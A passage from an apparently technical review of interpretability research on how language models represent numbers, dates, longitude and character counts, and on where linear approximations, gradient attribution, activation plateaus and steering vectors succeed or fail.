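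The distances also don't show that the manifold is straight. For vectors of equal length, the cosine distance is proportional to the square of the ordinary distance. If the cosine distance from 1 to 100 is twice that from 1 to 10, as a logarithmic scale implies, then the ordinary distance is only √2 times as large. By Pythagoras's theorem, the path from 1 to 10 to 100 then has a right angle at 10. A perfect logarithmic fit to cosine distances would thus imply a curve that keeps turning, unless the activations differ greatly in length. Cacioli obtained the same ranking of models with ordinary distances, but the two measures can't both be proportional to the logarithmic difference. The rank correlations, 0.93–0.96 for Llama, can't show which one is, if either, because they depend only on the order of the distances.

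Several controls address the number of digits and tokens. Log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance in the distances after controlling for the number of digits, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15% after controlling for log-magnitude. Llama stores 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, while Mistral splits all of them, yet logarithmic spacing fit better in both models. A set of 26 nouns, matched to the numbers by the probability the model assigned them, had no comparable structure, so word frequency doesn't explain the result. These controls don't account for which digits the numbers contain.

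Cacioli also found logarithmic distances for durations from one second to a year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. These results are less convincing because the stimuli mixed units. The units change from seconds to minutes to hours as durations grow, so a model that grouped phrases by unit would produce distances that roughly follow the logarithm. Cacioli's own check suggests that units matter a great deal, because equal quantities in different units had less similar representations than different quantities in the same unit.

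Finally, Cacioli tested whether the models use this structure by shifting activations along a direction fitted to the logarithm while the model decided which of two quantities was larger. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the shift changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. The paper's table lists this effect as 0.1 percentage points and its text as 1.1, but only 1.1 fits the stated ratio. The direction was also poorly determined, because the probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 points to fit.

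*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same decline for a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 and by 0.018 at layer 16. Part of that decline may come from the method. Each shift was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights when the activations are larger. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so the shifts were probably much smaller relative to the activations in later layers. Comparing the direction with random directions is fairer because the shifts had the same length. The direction still had 10.8 times the random effect at layer 16, down from 70.1 times at layer 5.

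### Short ranges up close

Cacioli explains the success of linear probes by the fact that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight locally. This explanation isn't needed to account for Zhu and colleagues' results, since they predicted the logarithm across nine orders of magnitude. Local straightness is still a testable claim about the representation, but Cacioli fitted only the full set of 26 numbers, not any part of it.

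In a follow-up that comes closer to a test, Cacioli measured distances between 13 numbers from 70 to 130 in six models. A logarithm is nearly straight over this range (a line fits evenly spaced samples with an R² of about 0.994), so if the representation were smooth, logarithmic and plain distances would both fit well. But logarithmic distances fitted badly, and each model's best rank correlation at any of the main layers ranged from 0.14 in Mistral to 0.44 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

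One reason is a jump at 100. Cacioli added one unit of natural logarithm, equivalent to multiplying a number by 2.7, to the predicted distance for every pair with one number below 100 and the other at or above it. This raised the best correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68. The logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by only 0.62, so the improved model predicts that every pair on opposite sides of 100 is further apart than every pair on the same side, which makes it close to a model with only two categories. Placing the jump at 150 in the range from 130 to 170 made almost no difference. The jump at 100 doesn't depend on the number of tokens, since Llama represents 99 and 100 as one token each.

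A similar but smaller jump appears at 10. For numbers from 4 to 20, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, whereas logarithmic spacing would make it 1.05 times as long. The best correlations with the logarithm alone were 0.60–0.93 over this range.

The jump still leaves much of the pattern between 70 and 130 unexplained, and the choice of numbers may be part of the reason. If the 13 values were evenly spaced, they were five apart and all ended in 0 or 5. In a model that also represents the last digit, 90 could be closer to 100 than 95 is, which would disrupt the order of the distances even if the rest of the representation were smooth.

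Over a very short range of numbers, both kinds of spacing can appear to be confirmed. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in several models, at a layer three quarters of the way through. The similarity between two numbers could be predicted almost perfectly from their difference, as even spacing implies, and also from their ratio, as logarithmic spacing implies. This isn't surprising, because a straight line fits the logarithms of 1 to 9 with an R² of 0.91.

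The *size effect* is more informative. Logarithmic spacing puts 1 and 2 further apart than 8 and 9, whereas even spacing makes the two gaps equal. Hu and colleagues found the effect in BERT, an older language model, for all the tasks they analysed. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared when the task was to give a greater number or the next number, but not when it was to give a smaller number or the previous one. The spacing in that model may therefore depend on the task.

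### Digits, waves and helices

Neither even nor logarithmic spacing explains how a model could add three-digit numbers exactly. On a logarithmic line, the gap between 900 and 901 is about 1/600 of the gap between 1 and 2, so a little noise would make large consecutive numbers indistinguishable. Other researchers have found representations that keep consecutive numbers distinct.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers and got the sum wrong, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. It also compared numbers about equally well whether they differed only in the units digit (94% correct) or only in the hundreds digit (92%). A model that compared noisy positions on a number line would do much worse when only the units differed,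 because the numbers are much closer together.

Levy and Geva proposed that the model represents each digit separately, on a circle. A digit t in base 10 becomes the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), which places 9 next to 0. They trained linear maps from the activation to these two coordinates, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and combined the decoded digits. On the remaining 200 numbers, this method got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The same method in other bases was rarely more than 20% accurate, with base 5 the main exception. Decoding the whole number from a single circle gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

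If Llama uses the circles, reflecting its layer 3 activation through the centre of one digit's circle should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10, and leave the others alone. For the prompt 375 + 0, for example, flipping the tens digit should change the answer to 325. In tests, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases. In about half, its answer was off by less than one unit of the edited digit, which means less than 10 for the tens digit. An edit along a linear probe's direction, adapted from Zhu and colleagues, produced the exact number less than 1% of the time.

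Zhu and colleagues had themselves found evidence that models work with separate digits. They gave Mistral the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the corresponding activation from a prompt in which the first number was 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the 6 had become a 9. They could use probes to decode the whole number up to that point from the activation at each digit, but the model didn't appear to use that number from there.

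A linear probe can also partly predict a number from representations of its digits. A linear function recovers a digit from its circle with an R² of 0.63. If a model represented the numbers from 0 to 999 only by three such circles, one for each digit, a linear probe for the number would therefore also have an R² of 0.63, although the model would have no number line.

Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe built from sines and cosines instead of digits. It outperformed linear probes and an exponential probe, which is the equivalent of a linear probe for the logarithm. This is evidence against a logarithmic account of the whole representation, but it doesn't rule out a logarithmic direction within it, because they counted a prediction as correct only if it rounded to the right whole number. A real but slightly noisy logarithmic direction would fail that test for most numbers above a few dozen.

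To test whether the waves matter for arithmetic, the same study took the four numbers whose vectors the probe misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) and adjusted those vectors to fit the wave pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the probing to every layer of six models and to numbers in ordinary sentences, and finds no model in which the wave-based probe does systematically worse than the alternatives.

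Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine waves with a number line. They report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalised *helix*, a curve that winds around an axis as it advances along it. In its simplest form this is

h(x) = x·v + r·cos(2πx/T)·u₁ + r·sin(2πx/T)·u₂,

where v, u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions, r is the radius and T is the number of whole steps in one turn. The axis gives the rough size of the number, and the angle gives its position within the turn. In their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum, much as one adds hours on a clock, and interventions on the helix strongly affect addition and subtraction.

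A helix of this form is evenly spaced, because every step from x to x + 1 covers the same length of curve, but it isn't straight. The distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 1 and 10 are as far apart as 91 and 100. On a logarithmic line, 1 and 10 are about 24 times as far apart as 91 and 100.

### Which accounts can be true together

An activation with thousands of coordinates has room for several of these representations at once. For example, a model could use

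h(x) = log(x)·v + cos(2πx/10)·u₁ + sin(2πx/10)·u₂,

which has a logarithmic direction for size and a circle for the last digit. Zhu and colleagues' probe would read the logarithm from the first term, and Levy and Geva's would read the last digit from the other two. Cacioli would see mostly the logarithm, because most of the 26 numbers end in 0 and so share a point on the circle. Levy and Geva explicitly allow that their circles may coexist with other, redundant representations.

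Representing numbers as digits partly overlaps with representing them as waves. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so placing it on a circle gives a wave with a period of ten. The tens digit stays the same from 30 to 39 and then jumps at 40, whereas a wave with a period of 100 changes a little with every number. A probe for one representation will partly succeed on the other, so good accuracy with either doesn't show which the model uses.

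The jumps at 10 and 100 are compatible with a logarithmic trend over the whole range, but not with a representation smooth enough for local linearity to explain the probe results. Between 70 and 130, where a smooth logarithm would be almost perfectly straight, the distances fit neither even nor logarithmic spacing well.

Even spacing alone fits the evidence worst. It conflicts with the success of linear probes for log₂(x), with β on PCA directions and with Cacioli's distances, and these three methods have different weaknesses. The same results count against the simple helix, because its axis is evenly spaced. The conflict would disappear if the axis advanced with log(x) instead of x, so that successive turns lay closer together, or if the models had a separate logarithmic direction alongside the helix. A logarithmic direction would be hard to distinguish from one that combines the number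 of digits with the leading digit, because the two predict almost the same distances on Cacioli's 26 numbers.

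## What small changes to activations reveal and what they miss

Probes, PLS and distance comparisons describe where activations lie. Proportional response, the last of the four claims that "linear" can stand for, concerns how the output changes when an activation changes. Infinitesimal changes take the least compute to study, because a single backward pass gives the derivative of an output with respect to every activation. But researchers usually want to know about large changes, such as what the model would answer if the year were 1600 instead of 1900, and predictions from the derivative can be badly wrong for those.

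### The first-order approximation

Let h be one activation, δ a change to it, and f everything the network computes from this layer to the output. For a small δ,

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ,

where J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the coordinates of h. If the output is a single number, J has only one row, the gradient. The approximation then leaves out ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between h and h + δ. This is Taylor's theorem again, applied to the later layers instead of the manifold, and for small changes the error again grows roughly with the square of the distance.

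The error can be much larger over longer distances. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a *sigmoid* function, and an edit to the activation changes z. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

| Starting z | Change in z | Predicted probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.1 | 0.000369 | 0.000371 |
| −8 | 16 | 0.006 | 0.9997 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
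| 0 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.9997 |

Both predictions are very accurate for the small change. For the large change from −8, the gradient is so close to zero that the approximation misses a complete reversal of the answer. From 0, where the slope is steepest, it predicts an impossible probability of 2.5.

The second derivative shows that the linear prediction is unreliable at −8 but not at 0. At −8, the length |f′/f″| is about 1, so a researcher who calculated it would distrust a prediction for a change of 16. At 0, the second derivative is zero and the length is infinite. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction made from −8 to only 0.049 and doesn't change the prediction made from 0.

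In this example, measuring the log-odds of "yes" instead of its probability removes the problem, because the log-odds equal z. That is a good reason to measure outputs before the network converts them into probabilities, but doing so doesn't help with functions of the same shape in the middle of the network.

### Estimating causes from gradients

*Gradient attribution* scores each coordinate of an activation by multiplying the coordinate's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the coordinate were set to zero.

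Activation patching takes a thousand runs to test transplants from another prompt into a thousand components. *Attribution patching* instead uses the gradient to estimate each effect as

(h′ − h)·∇f(h),

where h is the original activation, h′ is the replacement and ∇f(h) is the gradient. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all thousand components. It is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, provided that the researcher then patches the shortlisted components for real. But the shortlist can omit important components, for at least three reasons.

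An attention layer uses a function called softmax to turn a set of scores into weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens. With two tokens, the weight on the first is σ(a − b), where a and b are their scores. If a is 8 below b, a patch that reverses the gap moves nearly all the attention to the first token, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives a shift of only about half a percentage point.

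Normalisation causes a different failure. A model like Llama divides the final residual stream vector by its size before computing the output, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output. The derivative along the vector is therefore zero, and the gradient attribution scores of its coordinates add up to zero, even though the output depends only on this vector.

Redundant components can hide each other's effects. If the output is the smaller of a + b and 1, and a and b are both 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Actually patching one component at a time would also show no effect, since either one is enough to keep the output at 1. Their effect shows up only when both are removed, which lowers the output to 0.

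*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, addresses the first two problems by averaging the gradient along a path from h to h′. For a straight path, the estimate is

(h′ − h)·∫₀¹ ∇f(h + α(h′ − h)) dα,

which equals f(h′) − f(h) exactly. On the sigmoid from −8 to 8, averaging the gradient at eight evenly spaced points already gives 0.997, compared with a true change of 0.999. The cost is eight backward passes instead of one.

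The path between two activations affects how the total change in output is divided among the coordinates, but not the total itself. If the output is the product a·b and both coordinates go from 0 to 1, a straight path attributes half the change to each. A path that raises a first and then b attributes all of it to b. The division also depends on the starting point, and a straight path may cross regions that no natural activation occupies.

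### One linear map for many inputs, and one for each input

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used Jacobians to study how language models recall relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They approximated the step from the subject's activation s to the model's representation of the answer as Ws + b, where W is the Jacobian averaged over a few example subjects. They then applied the same W and b to other subjects. This tests the approximation over a wide range because the new subjects can be far from the examples. The approximation gave the model's answer for some relations but often failed for others that the model handled well.

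Hernandez and colleagues also had to multiply W by a constant greater than one, because the Jacobian underestimated how much the answer's representation changes from one subject to another. One would expect this if the slope near a natural activation is shallower than the average slope between it and another natural activation.

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) uses a separate Jacobian for every input. Golden freezes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and part of each activation function at their values for a given text. The remaining operations only multiply by fixed numbers and add, so they form a linear function of the input. Its matrix, the *detached Jacobian*, reproduces the model's predicted output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden demonstrates this on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

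The result shows less about linearity than the title suggests. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, so an exact linear map always exists at a single input. Golden states clearly that the detached Jacobian changes greatly a short distance from the input and that each sequence needs its own. A later version of the paper has the more cautious title *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

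The detached Jacobian is a less accurate guide to small changes than the ordinary Jacobian. Take Swish, the activation function x·σ(x). At x = 2 its value is 1.762, and freezing σ(x) at σ(2) = 0.881 gives a line through zero that matches Swish at that point. Increasing x to 2.1 raises Swish by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.109, while the frozen line predicts 0.088. At x = −2, the frozen line gives −1.762, whereas Swish is −0.238.

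The detached Jacobian can still help explain how a model arrived at one output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its leading directions in several models corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Golden". In a pilot with one example for each of three models, Golden also computed the detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it to other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The pilot is weak evidence that a detached Jacobian computed for one input transfers to others.

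### Activation plateaus

Real networks also have flat regions like the ends of the sigmoid. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave it ten-token sequences and, after the first of its twelve layers, rotated the residual stream activation at the last token in random directions without changing its length. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed.

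When a real activation was rotated, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which displaces the activation by 68% of its length. When the starting point was instead an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Researchers call the flat region around a real activation an *activation plateau* or a stable region.

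Part of the flatness comes from the measure Heimersheim and Mendel reported, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change, so even a perfectly proportional response would look flat at first. A quarter of the change would produce only a sixteenth of the divergence. The contrast with the artificial activations is therefore better evidence than the flat curve alone. The post also reports that edits towards another real activation leave the plateau sooner than random edits, but Heimersheim later added a note that a poor baseline may largely explain this.

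In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer in 50 steps along a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. They measured the distance between final activations, which does not shrink small changes by squaring them. The curve was typically flat, then rose sharply, then flattened again. The rise was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines.

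For a few pairs of similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest Qwen2 model also gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer that both activations lie in one stable region. A researcher who tested only such pairs would conclude that the output changes in proportion to the activation, and would miss the jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word. The contrast between the two kinds of pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more finely.

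The 2024 experiments covered small models and did not establish where plateaus come from. In 2025, researchers held the outputs of different parts of each layer in GPT-2 Large fixed during the interpolation. Fixing the *feedforward* blocks, which process each token position separately, removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention blocks had little effect. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the plateaus mainly to feedforward layers, based on newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

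Plateaus also become more pronounced when there are more layers between the edit and the measurement. The derivative of the final output can therefore be close to zero even if no single layer removes the edit's effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether the edge of the plateau is closer in some directions than in others. They used six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including one from the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had reported as an exception. They got candidate feature directions by averaging the differences between prompts that varied in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed activations along each direction in a pair and along mixtures of the two.

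Let a and b be the amounts of a push along two perpendicular directions, and a₁ and b₁ the amounts that reach the edge along each direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the edge for mixtures with

(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1.

If the first-order approximation held all the way to the edge, and the two directions had separate effects on the output, the squared change in the output would be a sum of squares and p would be 2. The median p was 2.30 for the candidate features and 2.02 for directions built in the same way from unrelated prompts. The difference is real but modest. If both directions are equally sensitive, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be about 5% longer than a push along either direction alone to reach the edge. This is consistent with the network suppressing small random disturbances but not features. However, a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.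 In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

If a small push along a direction has no effect, the model may ignore that direction, or the push may have been too short to leave a plateau, a region where the output barely changes. The lack of effect is therefore not enough to conclude that the model ignores the direction. The jumps in Heinzerling and Inui's population edits could come from crossing several plateau boundaries in succession.

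### Are transformer layers nearly linear?

The evidence for plateaus seems to conflict with Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They compared the activations before and after each layer in several families of language models and found that a linear map predicts one from the other almost perfectly. Their linearity score is

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

where X and Y hold the activations before and after the layer, centred and rescaled to a total size of one, and A can be any matrix. This is the R² of a linear regression, and it was close to 0.99.

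Most of that score could come from the *residual connection*, which copies the layer's input into its output. If a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as its input, and no linear function of the input can predict any part of that vector, the score is still 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.990. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the layers' contributions are small compared with the residual stream and that the score drops significantly when they subtract the input from the output.

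In a later preprint, *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) subtracted each layer's input from its output and predicted the layer's whole contribution. In another, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) predicted only the feedforward block's output and tested the prediction on new tokens.

| Study | What the linear map predicts | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | whole output, including the copied input | several families | about 0.99 |
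| Salfati | the layer's contribution | GPT-2 | about 0.95 |
| Salfati | the layer's contribution | Mistral 7B | 0.17 in the first layer, 0.93 in the last |
| Whipp | the feedforward block's output | GPT-2 | 0.22 to 0.996 |

The residual connection therefore inflates the score greatly in some layers and very little in others. Whipp found no general rule about depth. GPT-2's third feedforward block is almost exactly linear and its ninth is the least linear. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function, but its linearity varies across layers in a quite different pattern.

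The two results for GPT-2 differ partly because the studies predict different things. Salfati also calculated R² on the same data used for the fit, which favours the linear map. This could be a serious problem for Mistral, where there are only twice as many tokens (8,192) as coordinates (4,096). At that ratio, a linear map fitted without a ridge penalty would explain about half the variance of pure noise.

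Even a correctly computed R² can miss important errors, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. After GPT-2's fourth layer, two of the 768 directions contain 90% of the variance in the residual stream. Salfati reduced the activations in GPT-2's middle layers to the eight directions with the most variance. This kept about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441.

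Replacing a block with its best linear map is a more direct test. Whipp did this to the second feedforward block of two models. Perplexity rose by only 1.1 in GPT-2, where R² was 0.95, but by 63 in Pythia-160m, where it was 0.45. When Salfati replaced Mistral's last layer, perplexity rose by 1.71. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151, because the errors accumulated and each new layer received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

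Layers that are each close to linear can still combine to produce a plateau. Suppose that each layer maps x to 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves other values between 0 and 1 towards the nearer end. If the first layer's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a straight line fits each of the first five layers with an R² of about 0.99. But the five layers combined map 0.4 to 0.03 and 0.6 to 0.97. A line fitted to this combined function has an R² of only 0.83, and adding more layers brings the function closer to a step function.

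### How steering depends on its strength

The effect of adding a steering vector varies a great deal between prompts and can even have the wrong sign. If the response were proportional, doubling the vector's strength α would double its effect for every prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reasons for this variation in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't.

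Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction is a poor approximation of the model's representation of the behaviour. A curved representation would produce differences that point in many directions, but so would prompts that vary in irrelevant ways or a behaviour that is really several behaviours. The correlations are consistent with all three explanations.

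Finlayson and colleagues directly studied the effect of steering strength. They took activations from English text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and added the average difference between Chinese and English activations. They varied the strength by rotating each activation towards Chinese, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly near the original activation, faster as the rotation continued, and then slowly again. The model produced English tokens in the first slow region and Chinese tokens in the second.

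They call these slow regions *basins* and predicted that steering should work best when it lands in the middle of the second basin, which requires a different steering strength for each token. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia tokens for which the steered model's top choice was in Chinese or clearly not in Chinese. The remaining choices, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

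| Choice of strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, plain average difference | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| Fixed, tuned on other tokens | 68.1% | 11.2% |
| Set for each token by its basin | 69.1% | 10.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% |

The basin method beat the tuned fixed strength only slightly, though its advantage was larger on text from other websites (77.9% Chinese against 74.8%). Finlayson and colleagues obtained the last row by trying many strengths and keeping the best, and it shows that tokens differ considerably in the strength they need.

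These percentages don't establish that the response has steps, because the top choice changes abruptly even if the scores behind it change in proportion to α, and tokens that start further from the threshold need a stronger push. The speed measurements are better evidence. If the layers had responded linearly, the speed could still have varied along the rotation, but its slowest points would have been exactly half a turn apart, and the English and Chinese basins are closer together than that.

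### Edits that leave the usual activations

A large edit may move an activation to a point that no text would produce. The output could then reflect a malfunction and reveal little about how the model normally uses information about a year or a language. Heimersheim conceded that the plateau experiments may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that plateaus could result from a mechanism that returns stray activations to the manifold and gives feature directions no special role.

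The concern is justified, since models treat artificial activations differently. Finlayson and colleagues drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones and passed both through three models. Natural activations usually grew a little longer at each layer, while the artificial ones tended to shrink in many layers. At the best layer for each model, this difference in growth alone separated them almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997). After a few more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate, which suggests that the network had moved them towards more usual positions.

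But leaving the usual activations isn't enough to make the output jump. When Finlayson and colleagues followed a path between two natural activations, the output changed slowly near each end and quickly in between. Paths between two artificial activations generally had no fast stretch, although they lay entirely outside the usual activations. The boundaries therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned to distinguish.

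Even a short push in a random direction leads to an activation that no text produces, and the plateau may exist because the network corrects such pushes. Whether an edit is realistic depends on where it ends as well as how long it is. If a whole activation is transplanted from another prompt, some text does produce it, but it may still be out of place among the original prompt's activations.

When a model represents a quantity on a curved manifold, a straight edit can leave the curve even if it ends at the correct point. If a model represents the last digit of a number on a circle, the straight path from 0 to 5 passes through the centre, which represents no digit. Steering at half strength would end there instead of at 2 or 3. A path around the circle would pass through 1, 2, 3 and 4. Modell's steering vectors for release years follow the curve. Finlayson and colleagues list several methods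 from 2026 that also adapt steering to the geometry of activation space, including *Curveball Steering* by Raval and colleagues.

Moving an activation along the curve keeps the edit realistic. If equal steps along the curve change the model's answer by equal amounts, the later layers respond evenly to natural changes in the quantity, but they may not respond evenly when the activation is moved in a fixed direction.

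## Curved and clustered representations found by sampling widely

A researcher has to know a curve's shape to move an activation along it, and a sample from part of the range may not show that shape. Suppose a model places the twelve months at equal distances around a circle. A linear probe that predicts the month number from 1 to 6 for January to June has an R² of 0.99, so half a year looks almost perfectly linear. The best linear probe for all twelve months has an R² of only 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but their labels differ by eleven.

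### Days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without deciding in advance which quantities to look for. They started from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Several dictionary vectors in the same plane can together trace a circle, which a single vector can't, so they grouped vectors with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the results in two dimensions.

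They used two indices to help pick out groups that might be irreducible. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. It is near zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. It is high if the plane contains two features that never occur together, because one is zero whenever the other is active. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

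Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three that showed days, months and years of the twentieth century in circular order all ranked in the top 28. Combining the two indices in another way dropped one of the three to 105th. The indices are useful for making a shortlist, but Engels and colleagues still had to inspect the plots, and they don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

A circle in a plot of activations may not affect the model's answers. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it solved 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, so Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models use their circles. They fitted a linear map from five PCA directions to positions on a circle, moved the activation to the position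 of a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

That is strong evidence that the models use the circle, because the edit supplied no other information about the new day. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the results imply that the model uses the angle to determine the day. Positions between the days are meaningful too, since Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" lie further towards Tuesday than those for "very early on Monday".

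### Longitude

Longitude also wraps around at the 180° meridian, but most of the places people write about are far from there. If a model placed longitudes on a circle, a linear probe would predict them with an R² of 0.9999 for places in the contiguous United States, which spans about 58 degrees of longitude. For places spread evenly around the globe, the R² would be 0.61.

A higher score for the whole world wouldn't rule out a loop. The activation could also contain faster waves that complete two or more cycles around the globe. A linear probe can add these together into a nearly straight line with a steep drop at the 180° meridian. With waves of one to six cycles, R² reaches 0.91, about what Gurnee and Tegmark obtained for places in the world. Their data would make a high score even easier to reach, since few places lie near the drop.

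The difference between a line and a loop is clearest at the 180th meridian. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but their labels, 178 and −172, differ by 350. If the model represents longitude as a smooth, closed loop, the parts of their activations that encode longitude are similar. A linear probe would then make similar predictions for both cities, and at least one would be wrong by roughly 170 degrees. The distance-based score that Chen and colleagues used treats the two cities as neighbours, but it can't show whether the activations form a closed loop.

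Defining a single axis from extreme examples has a similar problem. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, add up the differences between pairs of seed texts and rank other texts by their cosine similarity to the total. They recover meaningful spatial structure, though they note that space is harder than time because the world is three-dimensional. If the seeds for longitude came from just east and just west of the 180° meridian, and the model represented longitude as a closed loop, the differences would be close to zero and the axis would be mostly noise.

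Location encoders are networks that turn coordinates into vectors. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) reports that the outputs of two of them, SINR and SatCLIP, are continuous across the 180° meridian, so they close into a loop. A third, GeoCLIP, gives outputs 1.04 to 1.30 apart for nearby points on opposite sides of the meridian, after rescaling to length one, where the greatest possible distance is 2. It would be impossible to tell which encoders close the loop using data from a single continent.

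Heinzerling and Inui intervened on longitude in language models by pushing activations along straight PLS directions. This could show that a direction affects the answer, but not whether the representation of longitude is a loop.

### Characters in a line

A linear probe for character count did not reveal the shape of the representation, even when tested over the full range of counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the residual stream.

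After the network's second layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which means a typical error of four or five characters, depending on how many long lines the data contain. A classifier trained with a separate output for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of five characters. Comparing the two errors would therefore not have revealed any curvature.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions. Ten dictionary features also followed the curve. Each was active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Between 45 and 55 characters, the curve runs roughly from one feature's vector to the next,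 so a researcher who sampled only those counts would find a nearly straight path. The direction of that path would not reliably predict how the activation changes near 100 characters. T-Tech's informal follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports similar features with hill-shaped responses to position in open-weight models.

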